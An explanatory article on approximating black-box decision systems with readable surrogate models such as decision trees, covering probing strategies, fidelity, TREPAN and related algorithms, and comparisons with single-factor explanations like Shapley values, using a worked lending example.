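# Decision decompilation: approximating a black-box decision system with a simple model

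## What it means to decompile a decision system

Decision decompilation is a way of studying an automated decision system whose workings are hidden. An analyst submits many inputs to the system, records the answer to each, and fits a small, readable model to the recorded pairs. This model is usually a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. A person can read the tree to see approximately how the system decides across all its cases, for example which loan applicants it turns down or which patients it flags as high-risk.

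"Decision decompilation" is not an established term in the research literature, which uses other names for the procedure: rule extraction, model extraction, global surrogate, single-tree approximation, oracle coaching, and knowledge distillation into a tree. A search for only one of these names will miss much of the work. Rule extraction was already a busy research area when *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defined its task as describing a trained neural network in a form that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) preferred "model extraction", and *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) borrowed "distillation" from the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

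### A lender with a hidden rule

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, define a *black box* strictly as a system whose internals are inaccessible, so an outsider can only feed it an input x and observe the output f(x). *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) also includes systems whose internals are visible but incomprehensible to humans. Decompilation needs only the input-output access in the strict definition, so a network with published weights can also be treated as a black box if the analyst doesn't use the weights.

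Suppose a lender approves a loan whenever the applicant's income exceeds the applicant's debt, and keeps this rule, f, secret. Incomes and debts are independent, and each is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An analyst submits an application with income 80 and debt 30 and records the answer, "approve". That application is a *probe*, whether or not it describes a real person. The analyst draws probes from the *probing distribution*, P, which in this example is the even spread just described.

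A tree fitted to a file of past cases is based only on the combinations of inputs in that file. Made-up probes avoid this limit because, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out, the black box will label any combination.

The readable model that the analyst fits to the answers is the *surrogate*, written g. It could be a short list of rules or a weighted sum, but most work uses a *decision tree*. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a tree in which each internal node tests one input, usually against a threshold, each branch represents a result of the test, and each end point, or *leaf*, carries a decision. Every path from the top to a leaf is therefore an if-then rule, and the number of leaves roughly measures how much there is to read.

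The smallest tree worth fitting to the lender has one question, "is income above 50?", and two leaves, approve and decline. It gives the lender's answer for 75% of applicants. To see why, picture a square with income along the bottom and debt up the side. The lender approves everyone below the diagonal. The tree approves everyone to the right of a vertical line through the middle. The two disagree in two triangles:

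- Income is above 50 but debt is higher still. The tree approves and the lender declines. The triangle has two sides of length 50 at a right angle, so its area is 1,250 out of the square's 10,000, or 12.5% of applicants.
- Income is below 50 but debt is lower still. The tree declines and the lender approves. This triangle has the same size, another 12.5%.

They agree on the other 75%, but the agreement varies widely with income. At an income of 95, the tree matches the lender 95% of the time, because the lender refuses only when debt is above 95. At an income of 51, the tree does barely better than chance.

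The 75% is the tree's *fidelity*, the probability that surrogate and black box give the same answer to an input x drawn from P:

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\left[\,g(x) = f(x)\,\right]$$

Fidelity depends on the distribution P as much as on g. For the same tree and lender, fidelity is 55% if the analyst draws only applicants with incomes between 40 and 60, but 90% if half have incomes below 20 and half above 80. A fidelity figure is therefore close to meaningless unless the distribution is stated with it. In practice, the analyst estimates fidelity by counting how often the tree and the lender agree on a new sample that wasn't used to fit the tree.

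*Accuracy*, unlike fidelity, is the share of inputs on which a model's answer matches the real outcome, which for the lender might be whether the applicant would repay. Fidelity limits accuracy only loosely. Suppose the lender's own rule is right about 80% of applicants and a tree agrees with it on 75%. The tree could be right about as few as 55%, if all the rule's mistakes fall where the two agree, or as many as 95%, if they all fall where the two differ. A tree with 95% accuracy would make better lending decisions than one with 55%, but it would describe the lender's rule no better. Since the aim is to describe the black box, the surrogate has to reproduce its mistakes too.

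### How far the comparison with software goes

The word "decompile" comes from software, where a compiler turns source code into machine code that a processor runs, and a decompiler works in the other direction. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists what compilation loses: variable names, function names and comments mostly disappear, loops and conditionals become bare jumps, and optimizations obscure the original structure further. A decompiler builds a readable program from what remains and tries to preserve the original's behaviour, but it does not generally recover the original source.

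Software decompilation and decision decompilation both start with something people cannot read and produce something they can, and neither claims to restore what the designers wrote. But a decompiler has the complete machine code, which determines what the program does with every input, while the lender's analyst has only a record of the system's answers to particular inputs.

*IReEn* (Hajipour, Malinowski and Fritz, 2020) focuses on this difference. The researchers tried to recover hidden programs from inputs and outputs alone, in Karel, a small teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Their method queries the hidden program with random inputs, generates candidate programs, and scores each by how many of the recorded outputs it reproduces. It then uses the outputs that the best candidate got wrong to generate the next round of candidates. It found an approximately equivalent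 program in 78% of cases. That is impressive, but the researchers had trained their generator on a very large collection of Karel programs, and few auditors of real decision systems will know that much about what kind of thing is inside the system they are auditing.

They also noticed that earlier studies claiming to work only from inputs and outputs used examples that somebody had crafted by looking at the program, so as to exercise each of its branches. Random inputs carried much less information. An outsider who probes a lender's system does not know where the branches are and can miss one entirely.

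Two different programs can give the same output on every possible input. No number of probes will distinguish them, but either one predicts the system's decisions equally well. Ambiguity is harmful only when programs agree on the probes so far but differ on other inputs. For example, suppose the lender approves applications with (income, debt) of (80, 30) and (60, 10), and declines (20, 70) and (30, 90). The rules "income exceeds debt" and "income is above 50" both fit all four decisions. A fifth probe at (40, 20) would distinguish them, but the first four give the analyst no reason to try it.

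More probes would fix that, but the surrogate still wouldn't fully match the black box, because it is deliberately kept simple. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe fidelity and complexity as objectives that can conflict, since the surrogate should match the black box as closely as possible and also stay small. A decompiler would be broken if it produced a shorter program that gave the wrong output for a quarter of all inputs, but a two-leaf tree that disagrees with the lender on a quarter of all inputs is the best available at its size. Whether the tree is useful depends on what someone wants to do with it.

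A surrogate tree approximates a black box's answers, but the order of its questions does not show the order in which the black box considers its inputs. *Single Tree Approximation*, a reference entry on the method, shows a tree extracted from a black box that works on heart-patient data. The top question is about the patient's resting electrocardiogram, and questions about sex and cholesterol follow. The entry concludes that the black box "first focuses on" the electrocardiogram, but the recorded answers can't establish that. The fitting procedure put that question at the top because it was the most useful for sorting those answers, and the black box may well process all its inputs at once. Similarly, the one-question tree puts income first, though the lender compares income with debt in a single step.

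### Reading the answers or reading the weights

Researchers who extract rules from neural networks have long classified their methods by how much of the network they use. *Pedagogical* methods use only the network's outputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the idea to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik, who treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem whose target is the function the network computes. Andrews and colleagues introduced the name a year later. *Decompositional* methods build rules from the network's weights and the activity of its individual units. *Eclectic* methods combine the two approaches.

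Decompilation as used here is pedagogical, meaning that it learns from a system's answers without examining its internals. The best-known early example is TREPAN, which grows a tree by querying a network and was presented by Craven and Shavlik (1995) in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Such a method also works on any other system that answers queries. The older literature called this property portability, and *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) connects it with the current distinction between "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" tools.

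*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents a decompositional method that uses a neural network's weights to convert it into a decision tree with no loss of fidelity. The questions in such a tree are multivariate, meaning that one question can combine several inputs. The lender's rule fits into one such question, "is income minus debt above zero?", which raises the fidelity from 75% to 100% with the same two leaves. This question is as readable as one about a single input, but a question that combined forty inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, would leave the reader with something like the original network.

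In work on neural networks, "decompiling" usually refers to decompilation in the literal sense. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, took programs in a small language called RASP and used an existing compiler, Tracr, to turn them into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They then trained a second model to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original. The whole network was available, and there was a true source program to check the result against. The networks were also unusually easy to decompile because a compiler had written their weights in a simple, regular form. A lender's scoring model that a learning algorithm produced from data has no such source program.

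### The whole system or one neighbourhood

A *global* surrogate approximates the black box over the entire probing distribution, while a *local* surrogate approximates it only in the neighbourhood of one case. The popular explanation tool LIME builds local surrogates. Guidotti and colleagues make a corresponding distinction for interpretability in general, which they call global when a person can follow the reasoning to every possible outcome and local when a person can understand the reasons for one decision.

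High fidelity is easier to achieve with a local surrogate than with a global one. For example, the lender approves every applicant with income near 90 and debt near 20, so a surrogate that always answers "approve" has perfect fidelity there and can be built without querying the lender. But it is nearly useless to anyone who wants to know how the lender decides. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of the region *coverage*, and argue that if two surrogates have equal fidelity and complexity, the one with more coverage is better.

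The choice of region can change the content of an explanation as well as its fit. In one of their experiments, they trained a neural network on a toy dataset with two inputs, picked one point, and fitted simple linear surrogates to the network's outputs inside circles of different sizes around it. The first input had a positive weight in the largest circle but a negative weight in the smaller ones, where the fit was closer. Whether that input appeared to raise or lower the network's output therefore depended on the size of the circle.

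### Who wants such a model

Developers want a simple model of a black-box system so that they can check their own work. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a fault a developer would hope to find before release. Craven writes that in medical diagnosis, users need to see how a system reaches its decisions before they trust it, and that a readable model can also reveal relationships in the data that nobody had noticed. He adds that developers don't always train a readable model in the first place because an opaque one predicts better on some problems.

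Decompilation appeals to auditors and regulators because it describes the system as a whole. Guidotti and colleagues report that in the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that had no field for ethnicity. The program inferred ethnicity from surnames and places of birth, and lowered the chances of minority applicants and of women. An auditor who extracted a tree from such a program could hope to find a question about birthplace in it. But the lack of one would be weak evidence that the program ignored birthplace, because a tree can omit factors that the system uses. The lender's one-question tree, for example, leaves out debt, which is half of the lender's rule.

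The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation calls for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Mostowy (2022), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, interprets this as requiring explanations for authorities and auditors of how a system works in general. When Mostowy wrote, scholars still disagreed about whether the regulation also entitled individuals to an explanation of their own case. According to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*, participants in that debate tend to overlook how technically difficult it is to explain a model's outputs at all.

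*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) treats simplified models mainly as a way to teach trained professionals what a complex system will probably decide and where it might fail. Professionals can keep in mind that the model is only an approximation, but this is harder for the people a decision affects. For example, an applicant with income 60 and debt 70, whom the lender has just refused, would follow the tree to a leaf marked "approve".

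## How the system is probed and the tree is fitted

The simplest way to build a surrogate is to use cases the analyst already has. The analyst submits each case to the black box, records the answer, and gives the cases and answers to an ordinary tree-learning program, which treats the answers as if they were real outcomes. In *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on a tool for querying explanations, this takes a few lines of Python. One line collects a neural network's answers for a data set, and the rest fit a tree at most three questions deep. In *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues call this method oracle coaching, with the black box as the oracle.

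To measure fidelity, the analyst sets some cases aside before fitting the tree. The analyst doesn't need to know the real outcomes of these cases, so the lender's analyst can use last week's applications, years before it is clear who will repay.

Existing cases can mislead the analyst if the developers also used them to train the black box. Suppose the black box has memorised the correct outcome of every training case. Its answers on those cases match the outcomes, so the analyst gets the same tree as someone who fitted one to the outcomes without querying the black box. The analyst learns nothing from this tree about how the system treats new applicants. Few systems memorise every training case, but cases not used in training are safer.

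A more general weakness comes from how tree-learning programs work. CART, a standard one, starts with all the cases, tries every threshold on every input, and keeps the question that best separates the answers. It then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups, and so on down the tree. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to change an earlier question. Each question also divides the remaining cases, so the program chooses later questions using fewer of them. If each question splits 1,000 loan applications evenly, the program chooses the fifth question on a path using about 60 applications and the eighth using about 8.

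Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, faced this problem with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many trees. Their forest predicted diabetes risk from 384 inputs, and they had 404 patients for training. In a balanced tree with 15 questions, the program would have to choose each of the eight bottom questions using data from about 50 patients. With 384 inputs to try, at least one will probably separate those patients well by chance.

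Someone who studies real outcomes can fix this shortage only by finding more patients, but an analyst with access to a black box can make up new patients and record the system's outputs.

### TREPAN, step by step

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to take advantage of this. It first submits the network's training cases to the network and records the answers. The tree starts as a single leaf. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a leaf, generates enough probes that would reach it, chooses a question, and replaces the leaf with that question and two new leaves.

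A probe can reach a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path to that leaf. If the path in a tree for the lender is "income above 50, debt not above 75", TREPAN generates a random income above 50 and a random debt of at most 75, and submits the pair to the lender. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, counting both real and generated ones, before TREPAN chose any question, so the last question on a path rested on as much evidence as the first.

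TREPAN draws the value of each input separately, using the training frequencies for a categorical input and a smoothed version of the training values for a continuous one. This ignores any connection between inputs. If the lender's high earners usually have large mortgages, TREPAN will still generate many high earners with almost no debt, and the tree will describe how the lender treats people who seldom apply. A later version reduces the problem by re-estimating the distributions from the training cases that reach a node, when those cases differ enough from the ones higher up the tree.

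TREPAN chooses which leaf to expand next by computing, for each leaf n,

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \bigl(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

Here reach(n) is the share of all inputs that end at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02. A leaf with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.

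A leaf's score is the share of all inputs that reach that leaf and on which the tree disagrees with the black box. The scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's total disagreement. In the lender's two-leaf tree, each leaf scores 0.125, so the tree and the lender disagree on 25% of applicants. The score is the most disagreement that splitting the leaf could remove, but the best available question may remove only a little of it.

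TREPAN's questions can combine several conditions. An *m-of-n* question lists n conditions, and its answer is yes if at least m of them hold. For example, a lender might approve anyone who meets at least two of these three conditions: income above 50, debt below 30, and five years in the same job. TREPAN can express this as one question with two leaves. A tree with one condition per question needs five questions and six leaves, because each combination needs its own path.

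To build such a question, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the answers and tries adding others. Each addition either leaves m unchanged, which makes the question easier to satisfy, or raises m by one, which makes it harder. TREPAN never uses the same input in two of these combined questions on one path, because generating a probe that satisfies both could be a hard logic problem.

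The combined questions make the trees shorter, but each question takes longer to read. In Craven and Shavlik's four test domains, TREPAN's trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions, with between 21 and 36 conditions in total, so a count of leaves would make the trees look simpler than they are.

TREPAN stops expanding a branch when it has strong evidence that nearly all inputs there get the same answer. Craven and Shavlik set it to keep querying until there is less than a 5% chance that the most common answer covers under 95% of the branch. By a rough calculation, about 60 unanimous answers are enough to close a branch. If exactly 95% of the inputs in a branch got "approve", the chance that n random probes would all get "approve" is 0.95 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59.

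In the lender example, this test alone would never stop the tree from growing. The boundary between approval and refusal is diagonal, and a tree with one input per question cuts the square into rectangles. However small the rectangles become, the diagonal will always run through some of them. TREPAN therefore also limits the number of questions, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15. This limit makes the order of expansion important, because a program that finished one branch before starting the next could use all 15 questions in one corner of the square. With these settings, the extracted trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases.

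### Sampling inside a branch

The born-again trees of Breiman and Shang (1996) also use made-up probes. As Bastani and colleagues describe it, the method uses rejection sampling, drawing probes from the whole distribution and discarding those that miss the branch under study. This works well near the top of the tree. But after ten questions that each halve the inputs, only about one draw in 1,000 reaches the branch, so a sample of 1,000 probes requires about a million draws. The analyst can check whether a draw fits the branch before submitting it, so discarded draws use computing time but no queries. Even so, in Bastani and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm could not generate many new probes at the deeper levels.

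Their own method, like TREPAN, generates only probes that fit the branch, but it uses a better model of the data. The model is a *mixture of Gaussians* fitted to the training cases, which treats the population as several overlapping groups, each with its own bell-shaped distribution for every input. Inputs are independent within a group but can be related across the population, for example if one group has modest incomes and small debts and another has high incomes and large mortgages.

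The questions on a path restrict each input to a range, from s to t. Within one group, the chance that an input falls in its range is a difference between two values of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, Φ. Because the inputs within a group are independent, multiplying these chances gives the share of the group that reaches the branch. If group j makes up a share φ of the population, its share of the branch is proportional to

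$$\phi_j \prod_i \bigl[\Phi(b_{ij}) - \Phi(a_{ij})\bigr]$$

Here a and b are the lower and upper ends of the range for input i, measured in standard deviations from group j's mean. The method picks a group according to these new shares, then draws each input from that group's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the range.

Suppose three quarters of the lender's applicants belong to a group with a mean income of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. The other quarter have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. For the branch "income above 60", about 16% of the first group qualify and about 98% of the second. Multiplying these by each group's share of applicants gives 0.119 and 0.244, so a third of the probes should come from the first group and two thirds from the second, all with incomes above 60.

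Bastani and colleagues report higher fidelity than CART and born-again trees at every tree size they tried. They did not compare their method with TREPAN, which also samples inside the branch, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the better model of the data. They also prove that, as the number of probes grows, the extracted tree approaches the one the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data.

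### Choosing the question

With the probes in hand, a program needs a way to score candidate questions. Bastani and colleagues use *Gini impurity*, which is the chance that two answers picked at random from a group will differ. A group that always gets "approve" has an impurity of 0, and one that is half "approve" and half "decline" has an impurity of 0.5. The *gain* of a question is the amount by which it reduces impurity:

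$$G(i,t) = H(f, C) - H(f, C \wedge x_i \le t) - H(f, C \wedge x_i > t)$$

$$H(f, C) = \Bigl(1 - \sum_{y} \Pr_{x \sim P}\bigl[f(x)=y \mid C\bigr]^2\Bigr)\cdot \Pr_{x \sim P}[C]$$

C stands for the conditions on the path so far, and the candidate question compares input i with threshold t. The sum runs over the possible answers y. The last factor weights each group by its share of the inputs, so purifying a tiny group adds little to a question's score.

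At the top of the tree for the lender, half of all applicants get "approve", so the impurity is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The question "is income above 50?" divides them into two equal groups. The lender approves 75% of the higher earners, which gives an impurity of 1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.375. It approves 25% of the lower earners, which also gives 0.375. The weighted total is therefore 0.375, and the gain is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125.

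No other income threshold gives as large a gain as 50. If t is the threshold as a fraction of 100, the gain is t(1 − t)/2, which is 0.105 for a threshold of 30 and 0.045 for a threshold of 10. But the lender treats income and debt symmetrically, so the question "is debt above 50?" also has a gain of exactly 0.125. With a finite sample of probes, the choice between the two questions depends on chance, so two careful analysts could extract trees with different top questions from the same lender.

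The gain is a stand-in for fidelity and can select a slightly different threshold. Among applicants with incomes above 50, the debt threshold with the highest gain is about 68, while the one that maximises fidelity is 75. Programs use the gain despite this small loss of fidelity because fidelity is a poor guide when choosing one question at a time. For example, splitting those applicants at an income of 75 produces two groups that both mostly get "approve", so the tree's answers and its fidelity don't change. The gain is still positive, at 0.016, because one of the groups is nearly pure.

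Mairhöfer and colleagues point out another problem with searching over all inputs and thresholds at once. An input with many possible thresholds has more chances to score well by luck. Income has thousands of possible thresholds, while a yes-or-no input such as sex allows only one question. If both have a similar influence on the black box, a CART tree fitted to few probes will tend to contain a question about income rather than sex, which would be a problem in an audit for discrimination. The CTree method reduces this bias by first testing which input has the strongest statistical association with the answers and then looking for a threshold. More probes also help, because chance then has less effect on the scores.

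### Where to probe and how often

TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues both concentrate probes where the training data lie, rather than spreading them evenly over all possible inputs. Even probing suits an analyst who wants the tree to match the system everywhere, but in most applications it uses up leaves on combinations of inputs that never occur.

Following the data can also hide errors about small groups. In TREPAN's formula, a leaf with a reach of 1% can never score above 0.01, even if the tree is wrong about every input there. If a minority makes up 1% of applicants, the program will usually probe elsewhere, and the finished tree can get every decision about that minority wrong and still have a fidelity of 99%. An auditor who cares about the group should give it a larger share of the probes and report its fidelity separately.

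Fitting a tree with 15 questions and 1,000 probes per question takes about 15,000 queries. An analyst can easily run that many if the model is on their own computer, but an outsider may have to pay for each one. Zhou, Alufaisan and Kantarcioglu, in *Data Mining with Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), give credit reports as an example, and add that a company may treat frequent queries as suspicious and block them. They limited their queries to 10% of the number of cases used to train the black box.

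With so few queries, the choice of each one matters more. Zhou and colleagues' better-performing method fits a decision tree and a support vector machine to the answers so far. The support vector machine draws a boundary between the answers and changes less than a tree does when new cases arrive. The method looks for unlabelled cases close to this boundary, where the answer is most uncertain. It picks the one that fits most clearly into an existing leaf of the tree, submits it to the black box, and refits both models.

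On a data set of 1,372 genuine and forged banknotes, the limit was fewer than 70 queries. The trees Zhou and colleagues extracted still agreed with the black box on more than 90% of new banknotes. They were also smaller than trees from a standard method that chose queries by uncertainty alone, and had similar fidelity.

Zhou and colleagues want cases that fit the existing leaves because such cases are unlikely to force the tree to grow, but a case that does force growth may be the first sign of a rule the analyst has missed. The tree might then stay small because the method avoided the evidence against it. They also tested the tree on independently chosen cases, which would reveal the error if the missed rule affected enough people. A rule that affected one applicant in 500 could easily escape both the queries and the test.

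### Decisions or scores

Some black boxes return only a decision, while others return a probability or a score. A score gives more information per query. If the lender revealed income minus debt, an applicant with income 80 and debt 30 would get a score of 50, and one with income 51 and debt 50 would get a score of 1. A lender that revealed only decisions would return "approve" for both, although the second applicant is close to refusal.

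But a tree fitted to scores may use a question to separate applicants who score 30 from applicants who score 90, even though the lender approves them all. That question is useful if the score also sets the interest rate, but wasted if the analyst only wants to know who gets a loan. The match is also measured differently for scores, usually with R², the share of the variation in the black box's scores that the surrogate reproduces. R² and fidelity are different quantities, so an analyst cannot directly compare an R² of 0.95 with a fidelity of 95%.

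### Choosing a size and searching for the best tree

The tree's size is a decision for the analyst, who can set a limit, as Craven and Shavlik did, or put a price on complexity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, writes the general problem with a price as

$$\min_{g}\; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g)$$

L measures how badly the surrogate g matches the black box f, R measures the surrogate's complexity, and λ is the weight given to each unit of complexity. For the lender, let L be the share of applicants on which the tree and the lender disagree, and let R be the number of leaves. The best trees with two, three and four leaves disagree with the lender on 25%, 16.7% and 12.5% of applicants. With λ = 0.05, their values of L + λR are 0.35, 0.317 and 0.325, so the tree with three leaves is best. A lower λ would favour a larger tree. The right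 λ depends on how much the intended reader can take in, so the data can't determine it.

A greedy program won't find that three-leaf tree. It fixes its first question at 50, which limits any three-leaf tree it builds to a fidelity of at most 81.25%. The best three-leaf tree has a fidelity of 83.3%. It declines everyone with an income of 33.3 or less, declines the rest if their debt is above 66.7, and approves everyone else. A greedy program doesn't look ahead to the second question, so it doesn't start with 33.3, which would be a poor threshold if the tree had only one question.

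Optimal-tree solvers do look ahead, searching over whole trees and ruling out large groups that cannot beat the best one found so far. The *Trustworthy Machine Learning* survey notes that an analyst could use these solvers to fit surrogates by replacing the real outcomes with the black box's outputs. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) argues that exact solvers make trees more useful as surrogates. Neither paper tests how much fidelity the solvers would add.

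The main obstacle to finding an optimal tree is computing time. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a practical time. One well-known solver, GOSDT, works best with a small or medium number of inputs, according to *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020). If the user stops it early, GOSDT, unlike a greedy program, reports an *optimality gap*, which is a limit on how much better the best possible tree could be.

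*Branches* (2024), a paper on a newer solver, reports running times that show uneven progress. On one version of a small test problem called monk2, the new solver found the best tree, which has 32 questions, in 14 seconds. GOSDT took 92 seconds, and a third solver, STreeD, ran out of time. A fourth program, MurTree, finished in about half a second with a tree that had one extra question, which would be good enough for many analysts. A proof of optimality also applies only to the probes the analyst gave the solver. If those probes missed a branch of the black box's logic, the best tree for them will miss it too.

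Some methods produce a single tree identical to the black box on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes one by Vidal and Schiffer (2020), called "born-again tree ensembles", which finds the smallest such tree for random forests and similar models. Unlike Breiman and Shang's similarly named method, it works from the trees inside the forest, so someone who can only submit inputs and read answers cannot use it.

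### Rule lists, decision sets and trees with models in their leaves

A *rule list* is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. The lender's best three-leaf tree becomes "if debt is above 66.7, decline; otherwise, if income is above 33.3, approve; otherwise, decline." A short list is easy to read, but each rule covers only the cases that earlier rules didn't decide, so a reader has to keep the first nine rules in mind to understand the tenth.

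A *decision set* avoids this by using rules that stand alone, so a reader can check each one separately. For the lender, one rule is enough: approve if income is above 33.3 and debt is at most 66.7, with "decline" as the default. With more rules, two may apply to the same case and give different decisions, so a decision set also needs a way to settle conflicts.

Some methods settle conflicts between rules by giving each rule a weight and adding up the weights of the rules that apply. RuleFit, for example, combines weighted rules with ordinary linear effects. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a large collection of overlapping rules can be hard to interpret as a whole, even when each rule is easy to read.

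A tree can also have a small linear model in each leaf instead of a fixed answer. This suits black boxes that return scores. If the lender's score is income minus debt, a linear model reproduces it exactly without any questions, while an ordinary tree would need many leaves to approximate the slope. SLIM builds such trees by fitting a linear model on each side of every candidate question and keeping the question whose two models fit best. This can be slow. GUIDE, an older method, first checks which input best explains where the current linear model is too high or too low, then looks for a threshold on that input alone.

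Other surrogates cover only some of the cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes "interpretable companions", which are rule lists that answer where they can approximate the black box well and pass the rest to the black box. A companion for the lender might approve applicants with incomes above 80, decline those with incomes below 20, and refer everyone else to the lender. It would handle 40% of applicants and agree with the lender on 90% of them. The reader gets a more reliable description of the lender's decisions on those applicants, but no description of its decisions on the other 60%.

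### Methods from 2026

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of approximating random forests on 67 benchmark data sets and 11 simulations. No method was best on every measure. SLIM was generally the strongest for numerical outcomes. inTrees, which builds a rule list from the paths in the forest's trees, was the strongest for classification. CTree and plain CART, both fitted to the forest's predictions, were useful alternatives.

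An analyst with a black box can't use inTrees, because it needs access to the forest's internal structure. That leaves CTree and CART, which are versions of the plain recipe and much older than the comparison. The comparison didn't test whether thirty years of work on choosing probes have added much. Mairhöfer and colleagues included only methods already implemented in the programming language R, and neither TREPAN nor Bastani and colleagues' method is among the 12. The surrogates learned from the forest's answers to existing cases, not to newly generated probes.

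In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) let a language model, GPT-6 Astra, choose the probes and write the surrogate. They built 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 clinical inputs. GPT-6 Astra could submit made-up patients through a calculation tool and receive their scores, but it had no access to the models' internals. Each surrogate was a formula rather than a tree, and it added up the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs.

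The formulas reproduced the models' scores on later patients with a mean R² of 0.976. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool, each of which could submit many patients at once. A human analyst's formula, fitted by a standard statistical method, reached 0.959. But the language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, so at least some of the advantage may have come from their size. A formula with 128 terms is also much less useful as a surrogate, since few clinicians could read it and keep it in mind.

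Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the models, both neural networks. The mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. Query access alone was nearly as good in this test, though two networks are a small sample.

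## How a whole-logic approximation differs from single-factor explanations

Most tools for explaining automated decisions deal with one input at a time. They might give one number for how much income matters to a lender and another for debt. Such a *single-factor explanation* can describe one decision or an average over many. A surrogate tree covers all the decisions and can show how inputs combine, but it is only approximately right.

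The lender that approves a loan when income exceeds debt can illustrate how a whole-logic approximation differs from a single-factor explanation. The lender refuses an applicant with income 60 and debt 70.

### Four questions about one factor

An *importance score* measures how much the system depends on one input. To compute one common version, the analyst shuffles that input's values among the applicants, resubmits everybody, and counts how many answers change. Shuffling the incomes changes a third of the lender's answers, and shuffling the debts also changes a third. From these scores, the analyst can tell that income and debt matter equally, but not that a high income helps and a high debt hurts.

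*Partial dependence* answers "how does the average answer change as this input changes?" The analyst sets every applicant's income to 60, leaves their debts alone, and records the share that the lender approves, then repeats this for other incomes. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the result for input i at value v is

$$\text{PD}_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\bigl[\,f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } v)\,\bigr]$$

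The lender's income curve is a straight line, with 60% approval at an income of 60 and 90% at an income of 90. The debt curve slopes down at the same rate. The curves show that approval rises with income and falls with debt, but not that the lender compares income with debt.

*Shapley values* answer "how much did each input contribute to this particular decision?" They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players, and SHAP is the best-known tool for applying them to machine learning. The calculation starts from the average answer and reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time. The lender approves 50% of all applicants. Among those with an income of 60, it approves 60%, so revealing this applicant's income adds 10 points. Revealing the debt of 70 then settles the matter, and the figure drops from 60% to 0. In the other order, revealing the debt takes the figure from 50%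 to 30%, and revealing the income takes it from 30% to 0. A Shapley value averages over the possible orders:

- Income contributes (10 − 30) / 2 = −10 points.
- Debt contributes (−60 − 20) / 2 = −40 points.

The two contributions add up to −50, the full difference between the average approval rate and this refusal. With 20 inputs, calculating the contributions exactly requires the average answer for more than a million combinations of revealed and hidden inputs, so an analyst working with a black box normally has to estimate them.

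A *counterfactual explanation* shows whether changing one factor would change the decision. For this applicant, the lender would approve the application if income were just above 70 with the same debt, or if debt were just below 60 with the same income.

The last two answers seem to conflict because they use different comparisons, but both are correct. The Shapley values compare the applicant with the average applicant, and debt counted four times as much as income towards this refusal because an income of 60 is already better than average. The counterfactual compares the applicant with the lender's cutoff, and a change of just over 10 in either debt or income would reverse the refusal. An applicant who wants to know what to do next needs the counterfactual, and the Shapley values could mislead them into thinking that a higher income would hardly help.

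### Local surrogates lie in between

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the procedure shared by LIME and other tools that build local surrogates. The analyst generates inputs near the case being explained, gets the black box's output for each, optionally gives more weight to the closest ones, and fits a readable model to the results. The tools differ mainly in how they generate and weight the nearby inputs.

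In LIME, the readable model is usually a weighted sum. Around the refused applicant, it would give income a positive weight and debt a negative weight of the same size, which is very close to the lender's real rule. But this works only if the neighbourhood is large enough to include some approvals. The applicant is about 7 units from the diagonal where the lender's answer changes, so every answer within a circle of radius 5 is "decline" and both fitted weights are zero.

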